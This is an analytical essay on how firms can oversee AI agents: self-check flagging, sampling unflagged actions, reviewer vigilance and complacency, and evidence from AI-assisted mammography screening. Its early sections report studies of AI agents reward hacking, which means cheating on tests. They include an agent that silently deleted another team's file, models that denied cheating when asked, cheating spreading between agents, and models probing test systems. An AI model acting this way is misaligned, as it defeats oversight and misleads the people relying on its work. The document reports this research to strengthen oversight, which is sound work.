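Running a program, looking up a database record or adding up an invoice produces evidence that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. In Jarmak's coding runs, an external test exposed bad work that one model had submitted. The agent that was waiting for Alex Turner could have caught its mistake by comparing the message's recipient with the staff directory.

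Outside tests remove only part of the problem, because a test covers only what its author thought of. If the agent writes its own tests, it can repeat its misunderstanding in them. An agent that wrongly assumes prices include tax may write code on that basis and then write a test that expects the same wrong total, so the test will pass.

Agents also sometimes satisfy a test without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes one of the cases. An agent that was supposed to free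 up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. It finished without reporting this, and an automatic test for free space would have passed.

The choice of model therefore changes p by a factor of almost 80. If each instance of cheating cost $2,000, a careful $2 review of every such task would be worth paying for even with GPT-6.2 Astra. If reviewers caught 13.6% of the cheating, the review would only just be worth its price.

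Asking the agent whether it cheated is unlikely to help much. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. Low confidence may reveal an honest mistake, but an agent that conceals a shortcut has no reason to report low confidence.

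What an agent knows about the test can also affect whether it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round. This is a good reason to keep some tests hidden from the agent.

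Vaid also found that cheating spreads. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. An agent's own confidence would not reflect this risk, so a firm that catches an agent cheating should raise its estimate of p for every agent that could see the work, and send more of their output to people for a while.

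### Sampling what nobody flagged

A firm can't tell from any of these signals how many errors it is missing. In the hypothetical company, reviewers look at 209 flagged actions a day and find about nine harmful ones. They would find the same number whether there were ten harmful actions a day and the self-check caught 89% of them, or there were 100 and it caught 9%. Planting test cases after the self-check won't show the firm what the self-check let through, because those cases test only the reviewers.

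Chatrath and colleagues could measure misses because they had the correct verdict for every case. In ordinary use, a firm generally doesn't know whether the work it accepted was right, so it has to closely examine a random sample of unflagged cases. Checking the ones where the agent was least confident would find more errors per hour, but it would not show how many errors the agent made when it was confident.

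In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution, which left 26.1% of tasks passed honestly. A firm that recorded only passes and failures would not have noticed the cheating. Two earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs and 3.4% of the successful runs they examined. They covered different runs and counted differently, so the gap doesn't measure how much they missed.

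Telling the models not to cheat did not remove the need to check for cheating. The strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under them, and some of the cheating moved from web searches to probing the test system itself.

Sampling unflagged actions helps the firm check whether their chance of being harmful is really 0.011%, as the example assumes. The rule at the start of this section wouldn't justify these reviews, because each careful review costs $2 and prevents only about $0.20 of loss. Sampling 200 unflagged actions a day costs $400, which roughly doubles the firm's review bill. If reviewers miss one in ten of the harmful actions they examine, the total cost, including losses from harmful actions, is about $4,800 a day, still far below the $22,000 for carefully reviewing everything.

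Such a sample exposes a bad self-check quickly. If 91 harmful actions a day were getting through instead of 1.1, each day's sample would contain nearly two of them on average. Confirming that a self-check is good takes much longer. If one day's sample contains no harmful actions, almost 150 a day could still be getting through. If 6,000 actions sampled over 30 days include none, the number is probably below five a day.

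The firm can learn more from the same budget by sampling some kinds of action more heavily, as long as it knows each action's chance of being selected and weights the results accordingly. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimates for its customers, the firm has about 80 of them a day and could review half for $80 a day. Reviewers can also check sampled actions after they are carried out, so that the agent doesn't have to wait and some of the consequences are visible. The sampling has to continue because a new model or a different mix of tasks can change the error rate, and Chatrath and colleagues' results hold only for the agent and the kind of cases they tested.

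The estimate of five misses a day assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful action in the sample. If they catch 90% of them, finding none in a month would still be compatible with about 5.4 misses a day, and if they catch 13.6%, with 36.

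## Do people notice the errors that self-checks leave?

Checking a sample of unflagged actions protects the company only if reviewers recognise a harmful action when they see one. How often they do depends on their skill and pay, and on three effects that psychologists have measured in the laboratory. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to get worse at spotting rare signals the longer one watches for them. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a target more often when targets are rare, even at the start of a shift. Automation complacency is the tendency to check a machine less closely because it has usually been right.

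The three effects are easy to confuse because the same working conditions tend to produce all of them. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. By then they had worked longer, seen more harmless prompts and gained more reason to trust the agent, so any of the three effects could be the cause. The distinction matters because a self-check can weaken one effect while strengthening another.

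### Time on watch

During the Second World War, British airmen watching radar for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he built a simple imitation of the job. A hand moved around a blank dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump, which observers had to report. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* puts the rate at about 12 double jumps per half-hour, or one step in 150 if the hand moved once a second.

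The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in Mackworth's results, published in 1948, detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and then more slowly. Many later experiments found the same pattern, with at least half of the total decline in the first 15 minutes.

Observers can miss a signal because they no longer tell it apart from the background so well, or because they have become less willing to report one when in doubt. Signal detection theory separates these with two measures. If H is the share of signals a person reports and F the share of non-signals they wrongly report, then

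d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means more reluctance to report. Suppose a reviewer blocks 90% of harmful actions at the start of a shift and 70% later on:

| | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | d′ | c |
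|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Later, if discrimination has worsened | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Later, if only reluctance has grown | 70% | 2% | 2.56 | 0.76 |

The last two rows have the same catch rate, and only the false-alarm rate distinguishes them. If the reviewer had hardly ever blocked harmless actions to begin with, the false-alarm rate would have had almost no room to fall. A growing reluctance to block actions would then look just like a worsening ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate*.

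Since 1963, researchers have disagreed about which of the two occurs (reviewed in Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement*, 2025). That year, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers became more reluctant to report signals, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that they became worse at seeing them. In the 1970s, Swets found that observers consistently grew more reluctant, and that where discrimination (the ability to tell signals from other events) declined significantly, it fell by about 20%. Parasuraman thought that discrimination declined only when events came at least every 2.5 seconds and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. But in 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that discrimination declined in most of them, including many with slower and simpler tasks.

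Thomson and colleagues later objected that many modern tasks produce too few false alarms to support such a conclusion. They asked people to respond to words for four-legged creatures and, for some participants, mixed in words for other creatures, which were easy to mistake for targets. When they compared responses to only the targets and these near-misses, they found that people became more reluctant to respond over time but no worse at telling the two apart.

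Newer methods also allow for lapses, moments when a person isn't attending at all. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first study to use these methods found changes in discrimination, reluctance and lapses, but later studies found robust evidence only for reluctance and lapses. A 2026 experiment cited in *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) found no change in discrimination. Klein and Feltmate still consider it unwarranted to rule out a loss of discrimination in every kind of task. The stronger evidence for reluctance and lapses is fairly good news for oversight, because a firm can probably do more about a reviewer who hesitates to block or has stopped looking than about one who can no longer tell what should be blocked.

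The vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time, is a greater problem for someone following an agent live than for someone working through a queue of approval prompts. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline if the signal stays in view. An approval prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, whereas the record of a running agent scrolls past. A self-check that replaces live watching with a queue should therefore remove much of the problem.

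### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. After later experiments, Wolfe's group attributed the effect to people who rarely find anything becoming more reluctant to report a find and quicker to decide that nothing is there.

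Reviewers in the hypothetical company should therefore do better on the flagged queue, where about 4.3% of actions are harmful, than on the original stream. But 4.3% is still low by the standards of Wolfe's experiment. Interpolating between its results for 1% and 10% gives a miss rate of about 21%, so reviewers would miss nearly two harmful actions in the queue a day. The company's daily cost would rise from about $2,600 to about $6,400.

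False alarms therefore cost more than they seemed to when the example assumed perfect reviewers. If the self-check flagged 0.4% of harmless actions instead of 2%, about 18% of the actions in the queue would be harmful, and by the same rough method, reviewers would miss about 13% of those. The shorter queue would save about $320 in review and about $1,500 in missed harm each day. Miss rates from studies where people look for tools in pictures may not apply to commands, but people probably do give more attention to warnings from a more precise self-check.

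Harmful actions are far rarer among the unflagged actions than targets were in the tests by Wolfe and colleagues. A reviewer who examines 200 unflagged actions a day would come across a harmful one about every six weeks. Even a reviewer who caught 90% of the harmful actions in the flagged queue might catch a much smaller share of those in the unflagged sample.

An experiment in *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) complicates this account. The paper first shows that models often pass people a lopsided selection of cases. The researchers trained models to classify images and hand the hardest 10% to a person. When one kind of galaxy was rare in the training data, it made up about 90% of the cases handed over by two of the three methods.

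The researchers then had 226 people classify 150 galaxies each as smooth or not smooth. For one group, half of the galaxies were smooth. For the other groups, either 90% or 10% were smooth. Average accuracy was 75% with the even split and about 65% with either uneven split.

People became worse at recognising the common kind of galaxy, whereas the prevalence effect would have made them worse at recognising the rare kind. People whose queue was 90% smooth galaxies classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% in the balanced group, and they got 86% of the rare non-smooth ones right. Pesenti and colleagues favour an explanation from research on multiple-choice exams, where students who have answered "B" several times in a row start to doubt themselves and switch. In the unbalanced groups, people were more likely to be wrong when they switched after a long run of identical answers.

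These participants do not seem to have become worse at telling the two kinds of galaxy apart. Accuracy in the mostly smooth group, averaged equally over the two kinds, was 74%, about the same as in the balanced group, and the groups did not differ significantly overall. The participants seem to have divided their answers too evenly, since they called only about 57% of the galaxies smooth when 90% were. They got no feedback, so they had little chance to learn how many of their galaxies were smooth.

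The two explanations predict opposite mistakes when people review the actions an agent has flagged. New reviewers who expect about half of the flags to be real might block too many harmless actions. Reviewers who have learned over several months that about 95% of flags are false alarms might approve too many harmful ones. When a harmless action is blocked, the agent usually only has to retry, so the experienced reviewers' mistakes are the greater risk to the firm.

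### Trust in a machine that is usually right

People's complacency about a machine depends on how reliable it has been, and particularly on how steady that reliability is. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants flew a simulated aircraft, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges for faults. They had to step in when it missed one. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or 56.25%, while for others it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes.

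People caught 82% of the faults the system missed when its reliability alternated, and 33% when its reliability was constant. When watching the gauges was their only task, they did well even with constant reliability. So people in this experiment became complacent because they had other work to do, which is also the main reason to use an agent. A developer who works on something else while Codex fixes a bug is in much the same position as these pilots.

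The three effects lead to different predictions for the two parts of an agent's work:

| | Flagged cases | Unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Weaker, because the queue is short and each case stays in view | Strong if someone follows the agent live for long periods |
| Prevalence effect | Weaker, because errors are more common | Stronger, because errors are rarer |
| Automation complacency | Weaker if most flags are right, but false alarms teach people to dismiss them | Stronger, because a check has already approved every case |

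The death of Elaine Herzberg shows how badly human supervision can fail when a machine usually works well. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode struck her as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at a mobile phone on and off throughout the trip. The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and it sounded an alert only about 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

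The board described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. It also blamed Uber's supervision. Uber could review recordings of operators at work but rarely did, and it had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The company had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only soften a collision rather than prevent it, and relied on the operator to intervene.

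Using one operator instead of two made each test drive cheaper for the company to supervise, while a pedestrian bore the risk. Nobody can be sure that a second operator would have prevented the crash. The warning came too late for even an attentive person to act on, so the operator had to notice the danger without the machine's help.

### Defects that pass the tests

Software developers face a different difficulty when an agent's code has passed its tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and an agent to write the code. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made the provided checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered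 only basic functionality, and they could read the code, run their own examples or question the agent.

They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. Most of them did look for problems, but few looked in the right place:

| How far people got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the provided checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
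| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

In two further tasks, people fixed the defect without going through all of these steps. The largest drop-off was between general and specific checking. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with a refund of the same amount would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code might not. In five tasks, people produced this kind of evidence but didn't see what it meant.

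None of the three attention effects explains these results well. Four of the session's six tasks contained a defect, so errors were common and people didn't have to search through hours of correct work to find them. People may have trusted the passing checks too much, but many also didn't know which test would expose the problem. A self-check that gives people a short list of likely errors would not fix this lack of knowledge, because they would still have to work out what was wrong with each item. The checks also missed the defects that are hardest to find by routine testing.

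People were nearly as confident in solutions where they had missed the defect as in those where they had fixed it, so confidence was no guide to success. In 34 of the 43 failures with a confidence rating (79%), people rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better guide. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. A firm could use very short review times to pick out approvals for a second look, but it shouldn't rely on reviewers to say when they are unsure.

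Programming skill helped people resolve the silent defects. Beginners resolved about 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people may not learn to oversee agents just by using them. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern supports Bainbridge's concern about lost practice.

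The study also tested whether seeing the agent fail makes people more careful. Overall it did not. People resolved 39% of silent defects before a visible failure and 40% after one. But timing may matter, because they resolved 12 of 24 defects that came directly after a visible failure and only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

That last comparison is very small. The 11 tasks came from six people, and three more successes would have raised the rate from 9% to 36%. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but they regard it as only suggestive. If it is real, people would rarely be especially careful with an agent that usually succeeds, and their extra care would end as soon as the agent got something right.

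### Reading what the agent did

One way to help reviewers is to show them the agent's work more clearly. A Microsoft Research team and a University of Washington researcher tried this with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes their three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used the agent's trace, a record of its plan, actions and screenshots.

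In the first study, participants ran the agent with its normal interface. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this assumption.

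Mistakes like these are hard to spot in a list of completed actions, because the agent failed to find something or never considered it. The full trace was also long and repetitive. Some participants noticed signs of trouble but decided to trust the answer anyway.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written answer with claims linked to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

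The third study tested an improved checklist, linked to the full trace, against the original interface. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each, two right and two wrong:

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

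People found errors faster with the new interface, but didn't find more of them. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly because people rejected two correct answers with the original interface and none with the new one. With so few judgements, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

The rise in confidence is more worrying, because someone who is surer of a wrong answer has less reason to look again. The new interface put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's trace described as met, even when the trace was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these ticks may have contributed to the rise in confidence. A self-check that shows reviewers what it has approved could have the same effect. The interface did save reviewers 41 seconds per detected error, but it didn't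 reduce the number of mistakes that got through.

### Remedies with measured effects

Feedback has some of the best evidence for keeping people attentive. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) had 595 students watch for zeros among similar-looking letters for nine minutes. Everyone had a ten-second pause after each of the first four blocks, but only half saw their accuracy for the block they had just finished. Students' ability to tell zeros from letters (d′) fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by 0.03 with it, or by about 0.7 and 0.1 over the whole task.

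Most earlier studies also found that feedback helps, although Robison and colleagues list a few in which it didn't. In some experiments even false feedback improved performance, which suggests that people try harder when they believe someone is measuring their performance. Feedback can also have lasting benefits. Soldiers who received it while training to spot improvised bombs did better on a later test without it, although their performance still declined during the test.

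To give accurate feedback, a firm needs cases where it knows the right answer. It could use planted test cases, with or without the bonuses the economists propose, or a sample of past actions whose consequences are now clear.

In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break or a telephone call also reduced or eliminated the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Klein and Feltmate describe a later clock experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes, about a tenth of working time, markedly reduced the decline. A notice telling reviewers to read each prompt carefully takes almost no time, but Mackworth's result suggests that it will achieve little.

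Practice with frequent targets can reduce the prevalence effect. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with common targets and full feedback helped people stay alert to rare targets afterwards. Other efforts to make people less reluctant to report a target had failed. The error-rich training set that Epping and colleagues recommend could provide this practice if reviewers worked through part of it just before starting on the unflagged sample.

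The best-tested remedy for complacency is to have people do the task themselves from time to time. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had participants watch the engine gauges themselves for ten minutes in the middle of a session. When the automatic system took over again, these participants caught more of the faults it missed than people who had relied on it throughout. Bainbridge recommended much the same for plant operators. A software team would do this by having developers write or fully review some of the code that an agent could have handled.

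The evidence from people working with coding agents is more limited. After the first three tasks in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks were relevant, and they understood the evidence better. No comparison group continued without seeing its results, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did only three more tasks after seeing their results, and Robison and colleagues' students worked for nine minutes, so neither study can show how often reviewers would need feedback over years of work.

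## Does the saving survive a full count? Evidence from medical screening

Evidence from breast cancer screening comes from real work and covers a much longer period than the experiments on attention. The AI systems used in screening only examine an image and return a risk score, so they aren't agents. But the score works like a self-check because it determines how much human attention each case gets. Most missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, so researchers can follow the patients and count the misses, which few firms can do for their agents' actions.

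### How a risk score changes who reads what

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists independently read each mammogram. If either sees something suspicious, a consensus meeting usually decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Fewer than one in 100 women screened has cancer, so radiologists spend most of their reading time confirming that nothing is wrong. Radiologists are also in short supply, which makes the second reading an obvious place to save their time.

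The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden tested a way to drop most second readings (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). A commercial system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also flagged the riskiest 1% or so, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious spots, but radiologists were supposed to read the image themselves before switching the marks on.

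The radiologists could see the score from the start, however, as the researchers intended. People miss more when they expect to find little (the prevalence effect), so a high score should make a radiologist less likely to overlook a cancer. Low scores should also reduce false alarms.

### What the Swedish trial found

Software randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Sixteen radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to determine which one. The last row of the table comes from the trial's final analysis.

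| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings with AI and found 76 more cancers, with only seven more false alarms. They recalled only 38.9% of the women the software marked with an extra flag. Recalling all of them would have caused many more false alarms.

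The trial changed both the number of readers and the help they got from the marks, so it can't show which change led radiologists to find more cancers. It offers some evidence that they didn't grow more complacent. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 20% more cancers with AI than without it, and over the whole trial they found 29% more. If they had come to rely too heavily on the software during those 20 months, the advantage should have shrunk. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were still learning to use it.

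A self-check could find more errors of one kind while letting others through, so the cancers that appear between screenings matter more than the ones found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports these "interval cancers", diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did. The trial is therefore good evidence that dropping nearly half of the readings did not lead to many more missed cancers, but weak evidence that it led to fewer.

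Gommers and colleagues also report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. These percentages may overstate the AI's benefit. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so the AI group had 76 more cancers at screening but only about 11 fewer afterwards. Random assignment should have given both groups roughly the same number of cancers. The remaining difference of about 65 must reflect some mix of chance, cancers that would have surfaced after the follow-up ended, and cancers that would never have caused harm. Treating the harmless ones burdens patients. Radiologists found no more of the least aggressive early cancers with AI, which is reassuring, but among invasive cancers the largest increase was in the lowest grade (100 compared with 67). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the trial did not measure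 overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Better software may not find more of the cancers that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares an older and a newer version of Transpara on past mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. Some of these were probably not yet visible at screening, but the pattern fits the theory of Amin and colleagues, in which a checker that improves while using the same evidence doesn't become much more independent.

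The biggest difference from coding agents is that a radiologist still looked at every mammogram in MASAI. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review let most actions through without anyone seeing them. MASAI therefore supports replacing a second reviewer with software, which is a smaller step than replacing the only reviewer.

### From readings to working hours

A 44% cut in readings reduces radiologists' total workload by less than 44%, because radiologists at breast centres also hold consensus meetings, examine the women they recall and see patients with symptoms. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated how this work divides at all 16 breast centres in Norway. In 2024, reading screening mammograms took 6.5 person-years, or 9% of the radiologists' total workload. If AI replaced one of the two readers for every mammogram,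 reading's share would fall to 4.5%. Hovda and colleagues call the effect on total workload low to moderate.

Even that saving may be an overestimate. They assumed one minute per reading to avoid underestimating the work, but readings in the screening database took 41 seconds on average. At that pace, the saving would be about 3% of the total workload.

A small rise in the recall rate can also cancel the saving. Examining a recalled woman takes a radiologist about an hour, as long as 60 readings. Hovda and colleagues calculate that if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra examinations would take 4.6 person-years, more than the 3.3 saved on reading. By the same timings, the saving would disappear at a recall rate of about 4.8%. In MASAI, recalls rose by 8%, which could be due to chance. An 8% rise in Norway would take up about 630 of the roughly 4,100 hours saved, so most of the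 saving would remain.

These estimates leave out licences, computer systems, local testing and continuing quality checks, and some of this work would fall to the same radiologists. Hovda and colleagues did not analyse cost-effectiveness, and the MASAI team's analysis was still under way in 2025. The Norwegian researchers conclude that the main benefit of AI may be finding more cancers rather than saving time.

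Software teams could make a similar mistake by counting only reviews. If reviewing takes 10% to 15% of developers' hours, as *The End of Code Review* estimates, a self-check that halved review time would free 5% to 7.5% of their hours. A modest increase in work that takes much longer per case, such as tracing a fault in a live system, could use up the time saved.

### Letting the AI clear cases alone

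Larger savings are possible if no radiologist reads the mammograms that look safest, an arrangement much closer to what self-checks do for agents. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, using 114,229 past mammograms from one American institution. They knew which women had cancer within a year (864 did) and which women the radiologist had recalled. They scored every mammogram with Mirai, an openly available AI model, and examined what would have happened if radiologists had never seen those below a given score.

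| | Strict cut-off | Loose cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms that no radiologist reads | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers radiologists had missed anyway | 19 | 82 |
| Newly missed cancers | 30 | 141 |
| Radiologists' misses among the remaining mammograms | 129 | 66 |
| Extra cancers found if they now catch 30% of those | about 39 | about 20 |
| Net increase in missed cancers | none | 121 |
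| False alarms avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |

The framework compares the AI with what radiologists actually did. Radiologists also missed 82 of the 223 cancers that the AI missed at the loose cut-off, so those 82 should not be counted against it.

The second adjustment is much less certain. With fewer mammograms to read and a higher proportion of cancers among them, radiologists might find some cancers they would otherwise have missed. Bernstein and colleagues use 30% as an illustration but stress that the true figure is unknown. At the strict cut-off, radiologists would have to find about 23% of these otherwise missed cancers to make up for the 30 that the AI had cleared. If they found only 10%, they would miss about 17 more cancers than before. The closest evidence comes from MASAI, where the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% amounts to about a quarter of the cancers that standard reading missed. But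 those radiologists also had the software's marks to help them, and some of the rise may reflect cancers that would never have surfaced.

The Norwegian timings allow a rough estimate of the time saved for each additional cancer missed. Moving from the strict to the loose cut-off removes another 44,093 readings and adds 111 newly missed cancers, or one for about every 400 readings. At one minute each, 400 readings take less than seven hours. The looser cut-off also avoids about 30 false alarms per missed cancer, which would have taken some 30 hours to examine. The programme would therefore save about 37 hours of a radiologist's time for each additional cancer it missed. That looks like a bad trade unless radiologists are so scarce that those hours would prevent greater harm elsewhere.

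Most of the time saved comes from avoiding false alarms, which a count of readings would leave out. But the simulation assumes that radiologists assess the remaining mammograms as before. Bernstein and colleagues warn that radiologists might recall more healthy women once they know the AI has already removed the safest cases.

The loose cut-off is also optimal under a common statistical rule, which maximises the percentage of cancers that the AI keeps for review plus the percentage of healthy cases that it clears. The rule therefore accepts missing another one percentage point of cancers whenever that clears more than one extra point of healthy cases, however much harm a missed cancer does. A firm that tuned a self-check this way would ignore the difference between a failed test and a deleted database. Bernstein and colleagues present both cut-offs as illustrations and don't recommend either.

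### When the AI is wrong

MASAI measured a net effect, which combines the cases where AI misled a radiologist with the many where it helped. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez reviews, isolated the harm. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. For each mammogram, they were shown a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

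| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions they attributed to an AI. These were wrong far more often than those of a tool in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings. The comparison is also between right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without any.

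A more accurate tool would reduce the average harm. If very experienced radiologists received wrong suggestions in 1% of cases instead of 30%, and otherwise behaved as they did in the experiment, their overall accuracy would be about 82% instead of 71%. But they would still correct fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. They might correct even fewer than they did in the experiment, because a more reliable tool could make them more complacent.

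Dratsch and colleagues tested wrong advice, but a self-check's most important errors are the cases it fails to flag. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. If an AI missed one cancer in ten, a drop of that size would lower overall detection by about three percentage points. MASAI's gain of 6.7 points is net of any such losses, so the software's help to radiologists probably outweighed them.

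An experiment with a commercial AI tool found a milder problem, at least among experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. Each radiologist read every scan with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart, and half of the scans included a false alarm from the AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 63% of the false-alarm sites as certainly normal without the AI, but only 23% with it. For very experienced radiologists, the figure was 63% both times.

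The AI also cut average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds and raised the share of aneurysms that radiologists found from 88% to 97%. But the inexperienced group recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the false alarms, compared with 9 without AI. A hospital that measured only reading time would record a saving, while patients and the MRI department dealt with the extra scans. Each level of experience included only three radiologists, so the differences between levels are uncertain. Still, in both experiments the most experienced people were the best at resisting the AI's mistakes, so it is important to know whether working with AI reduces their skill.

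### Detection after the AI is switched off

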